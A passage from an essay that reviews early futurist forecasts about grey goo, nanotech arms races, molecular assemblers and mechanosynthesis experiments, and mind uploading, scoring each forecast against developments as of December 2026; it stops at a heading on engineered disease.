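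In January 1999, Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but not "military red goo", meaning replicators designed as weapons. When Freitas's paper appeared, Yudkowsky asked whether military machines would wait to be swept up in "neat little nets". He argued that if the inspectors could detect the attackers, the attackers might also detect the inspectors and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that the computer rejects almost every wrong password, and concluding that the Internet is secure.

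The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that attackers always win. The Internet of 2000 was insecure but kept working. Nobody had a design for either red goo or the net, so neither man could know which side would have the advantage.

Finney's objection about timing was stronger. He noted that Freitas had imagined defenders able to inspect every cell on the planet, but attackers less efficient than green plants. Such a shield would be one of the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and he thought goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone finished building the shield. Even optimists about shields accepted that there would be a gap before they were ready. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, says that the chief purpose of regulation must be to buy time for building defences, which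 it calls by far the greatest challenge in the book.

Bill Joy wanted to give up the technology. He feared that a shield might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Freitas and Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. Their argument is plausible if the research is cheap and easy to hide, but much weaker if it needs a large, visible programme.

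### An arms race measured in hours

Goo that eats everything would be a poor weapon because it would also threaten whoever used it. The more serious military argument was about factories, and Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for Foresight's 1997 conference. He thought a self-copying germ designed for genocide would be possible but dangerous to its makers and probably easy to defend against. Yudkowsky called the paper the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen.

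Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to make arms races and crises more unstable than nuclear weapons had. He was drawing on Cold War strategy, in which an arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, because each side then has a reason to rush. A crisis is unstable if moving first brings a significant advantage, since that gives both countries a reason to act before the other does.

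If two rival countries had factories that doubled in number every 15 minutes by copying themselves, a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1. It could catch up once both sides ran out of materials and energy, which Gubrud thought might take only hours. Both governments would therefore know that the leader had a brief chance to win outright.

A crisis could become more dangerous even if the two sides were equal. Their machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where no borders separate them. As each side added more machines, the distance between enemies would shrink, and so would the time needed to destroy each other. Because a warning can't travel faster than light, a side that attacked everywhere at once might destroy much of the other's force before it could respond.

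Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to suffer unbearable damage in return. Gubrud described several ways nanotechnology could undermine this expectation. A country could produce missile interceptors in almost any number and dig deep shelters for its whole population within days. Insect-sized machines could disable missiles before launch, and swarms of sensors could find every submarine. He doubted any country would gain a large enough lead to do all this safely, but he thought fear of a rival doing it would be enough to start the race.

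He also acknowledged that nobody was close to building an assembler and that a serious attempt would cost billions of dollars. Countries might respond by building hundreds of thousands or even millions of nuclear warheads, which might restore deterrence in a more terrifying form. He expected the first systems to be slower and to need special facilities. A short delay would therefore matter less. If a factory took a month to copy itself, a country that started an hour late would be only about 0.1% behind.

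Gubrud's reasoning about incentives was sound, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown how close such incentives could bring the world to disaster. The copying time, however, was an assumption. He also thought that advanced AI could create most of the same dangers without assemblers, because a fully automated arms industry can also build more of itself, though more slowly. So his argument was about automated production, and it supported putting nanotechnology first only if nanotechnology was the quickest way to achieve that. Kosal later wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the promised class of weapons that would transform geopolitics "remains to be realized".

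### Why accidents fell down the list

An accident looked much less likely than an attack once people considered what goo would have to do. Freitas argued that a machine able to eat the whole biosphere would need long, deliberate design work, because it would have to digest an enormous variety of living material. In the near term, he worried more about simpler machines that ate something uniform, such as tyre rubber or road tar, because traffic would spread them.

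Bostrom listed several ways to prevent accidents. Engineers could avoid self-copying machines altogether, or keep them in sealed containers. They could make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Another idea, from Ralph Merkle, was a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines don't carry complete instructions and have to receive them from outside. If the operator stops transmitting, the machines stop copying. The Foresight Institute discussed safeguards like these throughout the 1990s and turned them into formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000.

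Bostrom ranked accidents well below deliberate misuse for this reason, but he warned that the two can be hard to separate. Nuclear reactors can't destroy the planet, but the same science produced large arsenals on high alert, and an accident with them could start a war. Armies might build similar arsenals with nanotechnology. A government might even deliberately make its weapons hard to control so that its enemies would believe its threats.

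In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further, arguing in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators, and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. A factory fixed to the floor can make the parts for another factory, with people supplying its power, purified chemicals and instructions. If one of its machines escaped, it would have none of these. The Institute of Physics's press release for the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still described runaway replicators as theoretically possible.

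This was a strong argument against accidental goo, because it meant that no one had an ordinary commercial reason to build anything close to it. Deliberate goo would also be somewhat harder to make, since an attacker would have to develop the foraging and digestion without help from industry. But this didn't weaken Gubrud's argument, because factories that build more factories can still multiply exponentially and make weapons. A week after the press release, Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the fear of goo had distracted people from strategic competition.

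### How certain was misuse?

The claim that misuse was close to certain depended heavily on how many people could attempt it. Joy and Bostrom both thought a builder would need no rare materials or large facilities. This is reasonable for a mature technology, because carbon is everywhere and a thief could hide an assembler almost anywhere. It is much less reasonable for inventing the first assembler, because Gubrud expected that work to need as many teams of designers and experimenters as a country could find.

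Suppose each group with an assembler has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one group does so is about 10% with ten groups and over 99.99% with a thousand. The Foresight Institute's chapter assumes that "someone, somewhere, somehow" will eventually get around the rules, which is reasonable for a thousand groups but not for ten. Catastrophe was therefore nearly certain only if the technology spread widely before anyone had built good defences or found a way to control access.

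The other uncertain claims also had to be true. Someone might give an 80% chance to each of four of them: that assemblers are feasible, that weapons beat defences, that builders can hide, and that enough people get the technology. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. That is still alarming, and it would easily justify research into the danger, but it is far from the certainty of Yudkowsky's 1999 conclusion that "the world will blow up".

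The chain of claims also included no date for assemblers, so every claim could be correct even if assemblers were a century away. That would leave plenty of time for another technology to become dangerous first.

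## What became of molecular nanotechnology?

As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler, and most of the predicted dates for one have passed. But in the past year a Canadian company has made and broken chemical bonds at chosen sites by pressing molecules together, a method that Drexler's best-known critic had argued could not work. Whether assemblers are feasible is still an open question, but there is more evidence that they are than when the network first worried about them.

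### The dates

The range Drexler gave in *Engines of Creation* doesn't end until 2036. He also guessed in the book that machines that could repair and revive people preserved at low temperatures would take three to ten decades to develop, and they would require assemblers first.

In 1994, Drexler said that someone counting on the benefits of nanotechnology should plan on 20 years, while someone worried about a rival getting it first should plan on 10. He called both figures conservative, because a cautious person assumes that benefits will come late and dangers early. The Foresight Institute considers this about the clearest statement on timing from its first decade. The two periods ended in 2014 and 2004, respectively. A date of 2013, which also circulated under Drexler's name in the 1990s, is close to the 20-year figure and may be a planning assumption that somebody repeated as a prediction.

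Yudkowsky made a bolder guess, that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". In early 2001 he told the Extropians list that the field had moved much faster than he had expected. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) also set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. He wanted the AI to come before nanotechnology, so his own dates left little time to spare.

Others on the list were more careful. In September 1996 Damien Sullivan complained of "messianic" fervour and worried that the engineering might be much harder than people expected. In May 1998 Greg Burch predicted that the full technology would arrive after 2015 but declined to say how long after, because he thought it would need computers many orders of magnitude better.

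| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | 1996 to 2036 | Open |
| Drexler's planning figures, 1994 | 2004 for rivals, 2014 for benefits | Both passed |
| Attributed to Drexler, 1990s | 2013 | Failed |
| Burch, 1998 | Some time after 2015 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, around 2000 | No later than 2010 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2025 the most likely year | Passed |
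| Hanson, 2013 | One to three centuries away | Open |

Every forecast date that has passed was too early. The forecasts that have not yet failed give either a very wide range of dates or a very distant one, so they deserve only modest credit. Drexler's outer limit may also have moved. On the blog Idle Words (2003), someone who heard him speak that year reported that universal assemblers would become possible "within perhaps the next fifty years", or by about 2053. If that was Drexler's own figure, his deadline moved back 17 years between 1986 and 2003.

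Hanson used a different method in *My Critique Of Drexler* to estimate that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. He guessed that the world had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and he asked for more expert estimates. At a constant rate, his percentages leave about 60 to 240 years, a little less than he estimated.

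### A prize that nobody has claimed

In 1996 the Foresight Institute set up a $250,000 Grand Prize for the first team to build and demonstrate both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. The institute says two entrepreneurs gave the money. One of them, James Von Ehr, founded Zyvex the next year. The institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists the Grand Prize as "yet to be claimed".

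The prize is unlikely to have gone unclaimed because nobody tried, since anyone who could build such an arm would have far better reasons to do it than $250,000. Winning required only two of the parts that an assembler would probably contain, and thirty years later nobody has demonstrated both.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. There would be no room for the fingers, because they too would be made of atoms ("fat fingers"). He also argued that an atom would bond to whatever carried it and might not come off at its destination ("sticky fingers").

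Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. Copies went to several dozen leading researchers, decision makers and journalists, according to the announcement that McCullagh (2003) circulated in *FC*. Drexler answered that his machines would have no fingers. Instead, a tool would carry a small reactive group, already bonded to its end, to the chosen site. The tool's shape, its limited freedom to move and the strengths of the competing bonds would then determine which bonds formed and which broke. Enzymes and ribosomes already direct reactions without gripping each atom separately.

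The two men argued again that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work in water and cannot make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that he was proposing rigid machinery that would work without water. Smalley still thought atoms would not go where a computer program sent them.

Smalley's objection about fingers described Drexler's proposal poorly. But he was right to ask which tool would carry out each reaction and what would prevent unwanted ones. Drexler had only calculations to offer in reply. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil defended Drexler's work but conceded that nobody had yet fully specified an assembler's design.

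According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley also feared that alarm over Bill Joy's essay would threaten funding for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's multi-billion-dollar research programme. The institute described him as the initiative's leading scientific spokesman. Foresight was a party to the dispute, so its account of his motives may be biased.

### Making bonds by pressing

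Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving a molecular tool to a chosen site. The recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. The researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked on the dangers of self-copying machines 25 years earlier.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can map single atoms. Physicists have moved atoms with such tips since about 1990. The tips are hard to use for chemistry because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end, and those atoms can change whenever the tip touches something.

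*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports a solution that swaps the roles of the probe and the surface. The moving probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon crystal, tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. Molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the sharp tip. Each has three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. When the probe passes over a molecule, the current produces an image of the probe. The researchers know what each molecule is made of, and after using one they can move to the next.

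To remove one hydrogen atom from the silicon, they did the following:

1. They took an image of the building site and chose a hydrogen atom.
2. They raised the voltage until the iodine came off the molecule, leaving a highly reactive carbon atom at the top.
3. They lined this carbon atom up with the hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
4. They brought the two sides 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer, pulled them apart and took another image. If nothing had changed, they tried again 50 picometres deeper.
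5. Once the hydrogen had moved to the molecule, they checked the site with a different, unused molecule.

The team removed hydrogen from silicon in 27 of 28 trials. The experiments ran at 4.4 K, just above absolute zero, where heat could not have driven the reaction. At the wider spacing the team modelled, the energy barrier for the hydrogen atom was about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at that temperature. Moving the two sides closer made the barrier disappear. Other laboratories had been removing hydrogen from silicon with electric current since the 1990s, so the new achievement was doing it reliably by motion alone.

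An assembler must also add material. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported placing pairs of carbon atoms on the same kind of surface at 4 K (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms, then pressed an activated molecule against the gap. One of the molecule's carbon atoms bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the molecule away, its head usually broke off and stayed behind. Calculations had put the strengths of the two competing bonds within about 1% of each other, too close to predict reliably which would break.

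The team then built a pattern of two four-atom carbon chains standing side by side, which took four placements:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit to match | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

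If the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds on the first attempt about 70% of the time. The last step was the hardest, perhaps because the neighboring finished chain could also react. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool removed a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of depositing its carbon. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate units, with 18 carbon atoms in total. The finished structures lasted for days at least.

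Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an appraisal in a cryonics newsletter, concludes that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems were design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these limited systems. Cryonicists have a strong reason to want Drexler to be right, because they hope molecular machines will revive frozen patients. The conclusion is still fair, since the experiments make bonds of the disputed kind in a vacuum without using many manipulators at once.

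Stickiness was a real problem, though. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coating, and the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often a silicon atom stuck to the tool and came away with it. Because the outcomes were so unpredictable, the team could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five consecutive steps.

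They then redesigned the tool to make use of this fault. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium atom that held its head with a carbon atom, which bonds more strongly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, which is about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. With no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%, but the result shows that chemists can choose what a tool does by changing its structure. All of this work comes from one company, which has filed patents on it and keeps the underlying data private.

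### From 18 atoms to a billion

Suppose a structure needs 100 steps, each with a 93% chance of success, and nobody can correct a mistake. The chance of finishing without a fault is 0.93^100, or about 0.07%, so a builder would need about 1,400 attempts, on average, to get one perfect copy. Each step would have to work 99.3% of the time to give the builder an even chance of success on the first attempt.

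Drexler's imagined replicator had a billion atoms. Building a copy at two atoms per step would take 500 million steps. To have an even chance of a faultless copy, the process could fail only about once in 700 million steps.

Correcting errors makes the problem much easier. If every failed step could be retried at the same site, 100 successes would take only about 108 attempts. Researchers can inspect each result with the microscope before the next step, and in one case Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom left by an operation. But a carbon chain bonded in the wrong place may be much harder to fix, and nobody has published a repair rate for such errors.

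A builder could also make small pieces, throw away the bad ones and join the rest. In 1986, Drexler described genetic engineers doing this with DNA. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, about 48% of ten-step pieces would be perfect, so a builder would need about 21 pieces to get ten good ones. The method works for DNA because enzymes can splice the pieces together. CBN has not shown an equivalent for carbon structures on silicon.

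Speed is a separate obstacle. If each placement added two atoms and took one second, placing a billion atoms would take 16 years. Drexler's replicator was supposed to place that many in 1,000 seconds. The actual experiments were slower than one placement per second, because the team stopped to take an image after every approach. Each molecule also works only once, so a self-copying machine would need some way to recharge its tools. Placing even these few atoms takes a large microscope in a vacuum chamber, which cannot copy itself.

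The experiments therefore support the claim that controlled bond-making is possible, but give much weaker support to the claim that a machine can copy itself. They don't show how dangerous such a machine would be. They also came too late to change which technology arrived first. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, Clark (2026) told the Extropians' present-day mailing list that he had wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, and had concluded about four years earlier that it would be AI.

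### Why has it taken so long?

Technical difficulty probably explains most of the delay. In *Nanotech*, Platt (1993) described a robot arm of about four million atoms that Drexler and Merkle were designing. Thirty-three years later, the largest carbon pattern in the CBN papers has 18 atoms. Making it took specially designed molecules, a new kind of probe and temperatures close to absolute zero. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who pioneered molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise in nanofabrication grew.

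Drexler's supporters put more weight on the lack of funding, and they have a case. Mainstream programmes mostly funded other work, and the Foresight Institute admits that the grey goo scenario put off many scientists, who did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. The first CBN paper has sixty authors, which suggests the work needs a large team. A team that size in 2000 might well have done the same experiments years earlier.

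Zyvex did have some money and a committed founder. Its explicit goal, according to a passage quoted in a January 2000 message to the Extropians list, was to build the assembler, but it didn't succeed. Gubrud had thought that an effort of several billion dollars was necessary, and Zyvex's was much smaller, so its failure is evidence only that a little money wouldn't have been enough.

The broader use of the word "nanotechnology", which Foresight had contested since 1987, made it harder to raise that money. A government could spend billions on nanotechnology without bringing an assembler any closer. Drexler was still complaining about the broader usage in January 2015, according to notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015). That usage explains where the funding went, but it did not make the chemistry any harder.

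Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger sympathetic to Drexler, once wrote that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had had credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it. After reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the world respond to COVID-19, he decided that fear would not have been enough. Drexler had assumed that at least one government could still run projects like Manhattan and Apollo. McCluskey now thinks the ability to put the best people in charge of so many resources was unusual, and that the United States had it only from about 1940 to 1969.

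This is hard to test. The rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines counts against it, although the vaccines needed much less new basic science than an assembler would. A simpler difference from the Manhattan Project is that its physicists knew which materials they had to produce and roughly how a bomb would work, while nobody has ever had a complete design for an assembler.

McCluskey's explanation for the lack of private investment is more convincing. He thought development might take 10 to 20 years on a typical budget, which is too long for most investors. He also thought that whoever built the first assembler might not keep the profits. People would use the early machines partly to build better ones, and a latecomer could overtake the pioneer, much as Microsoft and Apple profited from operating systems after IBM and Bell Labs had done the early work. Computer chip manufacturers could sell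 each generation and use the income to develop the next, but an unfinished assembler would be worth very little.

Protein design is the best example of a route that did produce useful results along the way, and it was the route Drexler had recommended. In 1986 some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon, because they could not predict how natural ones folded. Drexler argued, correctly, that designing a protein to fold predictably was a different and easier problem. David Baker's group designed a protein with a new fold in 2003, long before computers could reliably predict the folds of natural proteins. Baker won a Feynman Prize from Foresight in 2004 and a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

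But Drexler saw designed proteins as only the first step towards assemblers. That step worked, and most protein designers had reason to stop there because they could already make medicines, vaccines and enzymes.

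## What became of mind uploading?

As of December 2026, nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or even a worm. Scientists have complete wiring maps of a few very small brains and have run computer models based on them, but the best-known models cannot learn. The forecasters' clearest mistake was that several of them expected uploads to come before human-level AI, which now looks very unlikely.

### Why people feared something they wanted

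Many transhumanists hoped to be uploaded, because a mind stored as software could have backups and might never have to die. But software can also be copied, sped up and edited, and this led to two quite different fears.

One feared outcome of mind uploading was that a single upload would take over, which Bostrom put first among his "shrieks" in 2002. He thought such an upload might rapidly perfect nanotechnology, and that in the worst case the resulting world would be "worse than worthless". The scenario depends on the upload improving itself quickly, before other people can upload and catch up.

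The other fear was about wages, and it came from an author who was mostly excited about uploading. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in the Extropians' magazine, Hanson (1994) wrote that nine years of AI research had given him the impression that AI might be extremely hard to design. If so, computers might match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small parts of the brain, such as single cells, respond to their neighbours. Engineers could then copy a whole brain without understanding how it works, much as programmers can move software they don't understand to a new kind of computer.

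Hanson illustrated the consequences with a contract lawyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that such lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that running an upload costs $10,000. An uploaded lawyer willing to work for $12,000 can borrow money to copy herself, and the copy can repay the loan from her wages. Copying remains worthwhile until the growing supply of lawyers lowers the wage to $12,000. A human lawyer who needs $40,000 for food and rent then has to find other work. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, and a large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one woman.

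Over time, uploads who accepted hard lives and low pay would outnumber the rest, so wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. Hanson expected these uploads to think differently about death. If a copy ran out of money and had to be shut down, they might see this as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Bostrom listed a similar process, in which evolution slowly erodes people's core values, among his "whimpers".

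Hanson still opposed a ban. He expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares could stop working and get richer, and governments could tax uploads to compensate the losers. He also argued that delay would make the change more sudden and unequal, because computers would keep improving and the first uploads would be faster and cheaper. His reasoning shows only that everyone could gain, and he admitted that many people might not spread their investments and that politicians often miss deals that would benefit everybody.

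### What an upload needs

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, the technical name for running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Hanson, Merkle, Freitas and Leitl, all from the old network, took part alongside neuroscientists and microscopy experts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, for the three steps of uploading: scanning a brain, interpreting the images and running the resulting model. The workshop's consensus was that scanning would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. The computer would also have to simulate a body and its surroundings.

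The computing power needed depends greatly on how much of the brain's detail must be simulated. The roadmap extended two trends in computer prices to estimate when $1 million would buy enough to simulate a human brain at normal speed.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Cautious trend | Optimistic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
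| Each neuron's firing | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| The chemicals within each neuron as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The consensus at the workshop was that emulation would need the level of detail in one of the middle three rows of the table. A $1 billion project could start 19 years earlier on the cautious trend, or 11 years earlier on the optimistic one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the brain's electrical activity provided enough detail.

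Brain emulation assumes that detail below some level doesn't matter. A programmer can copy what a computer does without simulating its electrons, because small electrical fluctuations don't change a one into a zero. If brains have no such level, emulation may be impossible.

The optimistic trend wrongly implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations per second in 2019. The cautious trend, which implied that a $1 billion machine would reach that speed in about 2023, was close. The American supercomputer Frontier reached it in 2022 for about $600 million.

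Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later treated uncertainties such as the level of detail and the size of the budget as random draws. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the chance at about 50%, though it attributes that figure to the 2008 roadmap.

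### A wiring map is not a running mind

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the newest full survey of the field, distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal process as the brain. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would remember the event or know that it had forgotten.

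A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, and by itself it does nothing.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Best-known running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete | Crawls, but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Walks and grooms, but cannot form memories |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Small regions only |
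| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

The worm is the best test of how useful a map of neural connections is, because biologists have had one since 1986. The best recordings still cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once. In one set of experiments, researchers switched on neurons with light and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. A model called BAAIWorm can reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl. A real worm can also learn which smells mean food, but the model cannot learn because its connections never change, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*.

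Progress on the fruit fly has been much faster. The FlyWire project published a complete map of a female fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons. That year a group at Berkeley used the wiring to model how a fly responds to sugar. When they stimulated the virtual taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. They had to silence most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of the whole brain making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly cannot form a memory.

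A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system followed in September 2026. It covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Checking it by hand took 44 person-years, according to the Chinese news report 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). At that rate, checking a map of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, even if human neurons were as simple as a fly's.

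Within days, hobbyists had connected the male fly's map to Minecraft, Doom and the virtual reality game Beat Saber. Some viewers worried that people were torturing uploaded flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it made little use of what it saw. Demonstrations like these are weak evidence for emulation, because the software around the map may be producing most of the behavior.

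The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The simulation was a useful test of the hardware, but it did not reproduce any person's mind.

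### The missing measurements

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier. Schons estimates that a simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 modern graphics chips, which large data centres already have. But nobody has the measurements needed to set the model's parameters. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry, and much of a connection's strength depends on chemistry.

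Learning is even harder to simulate, because biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds but much less about how its connections change over hours and days. They can't watch these changes happen, because imaging brain tissue in enough detail destroys it. An upload without those changes might behave normally for a few minutes but would never form a lasting memory. It would make a poor worker in Hanson's economy, where uploads have to learn new jobs, although an employer could still restart a trained copy for each short task.

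Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that hand-checking a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that reduces the checking needed about 80-fold. Schons thinks the whole mouse map could now take about five years and $100 million.

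He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic because they will combine data from many individuals. A generic human emulation would be a great scientific achievement, but it would not be an upload because it would not reproduce any particular person's mind.

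### Why AI came first

| Claim | What the forecasters held | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A computer can run a copy of a person's mind | Nobody has fully emulated any animal | Open |
| Date | Before mid-century, if electrical detail is enough | More than 23 years left | Open |
| Order of arrival | Uploads before human-level AI | AI is far ahead | Fail |
| Route | Slice, image, trace and model a brain | Works for mapping flies, unproven for minds | Open |
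| Harm | One upload takes over, or copies drive down wages | No uploads to test it | Open |

Bostrom only supposed that uploads would come first, but Hanson called his scenario "rather likely", so the mistake counts more against Hanson. He suggested that early uploads might write novels, do mathematics or practise contract law, and AI now does all three kinds of work. If the test is whether uploads arrive before AI matches people at everything, the order is not yet settled. Uploading would have to advance from an incomplete simulation of a worm to a complete simulation of a human before AI reaches that point.

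Moravec, who belonged to these circles, avoided the mistake. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), published two months after Hanson's essay, he expected growing computer power to produce, within half a century, robots that could learn like mammals.

Hanson had compared copying a brain with designing intelligence from scratch. Learning from data avoids much of the difficulty of both. Engineers write a fairly simple procedure that adjusts a program until it fits a huge number of examples. They don't need to understand the resulting program, which Hanson had considered an advantage of uploading. The examples are also far easier to get than the measurements for an emulation, which must all come from living or carefully preserved tissue. People had already put vast amounts of writing online.

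Most of the money went to AI, the method that worked. A language model half as good as a person can still earn something, while Hanson himself expected a nearly finished upload to go mad. The 2026 memo estimates spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. More money would have sped up emulation but probably would not have put it ahead of AI, since the missing measurements required new instruments as well as bigger budgets.

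Hanson developed his scenario in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about a society of emulations, or "ems". He also explained why he did not expect ordinary software to reach human abilities before emulations did. He reasoned much as he had about nanotechnology, this time asking experienced AI researchers how far their field had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries. This estimate assumes that progress will stay steady and that researchers can tell how far away the goal is. The 2008 roadmap had warned that AI has no clear measure of that distance, and had named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

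Hanson was modest about the book's details, putting the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. A 2016 review on Econlib granted the technology but found that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous".

The argument about wages may outlast the forecast about brain uploading, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. Hanson saw this in 1994, when he advised readers to prepare for AI as they would for uploads, by owning things other than their ability to work.

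The takeover Bostrom described now looks less likely as a first step, because an upload that needs 20,000 chips to think at normal speed can't easily get far ahead in secret. But Hanson's point about delay weakens this argument, since chips could be far cheaper by the time anyone has a good enough scan.

When uploads arrive may also depend on AI. The memo estimates that even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce a human emulation, and more likely over a year, because laboratories would still have to preserve, slice and image real brains and test the method on animals first. Schons also expects the physical work to limit how much AI can help. Anyone who wants to be uploaded therefore has to hope that the arrival of superintelligence goes well.

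## How did the forecasts about engineered disease turn out?

Engineered disease was the only new danger on the futurists' lists that people could already produce. By 2001, biologists had altered a virus so that it killed vaccinated animals. But no known biological attack since 1995 has killed more than five people. COVID-19, the only disaster large enough to match the forecasts, may not have involved engineering.

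### A deadly virus made by accident

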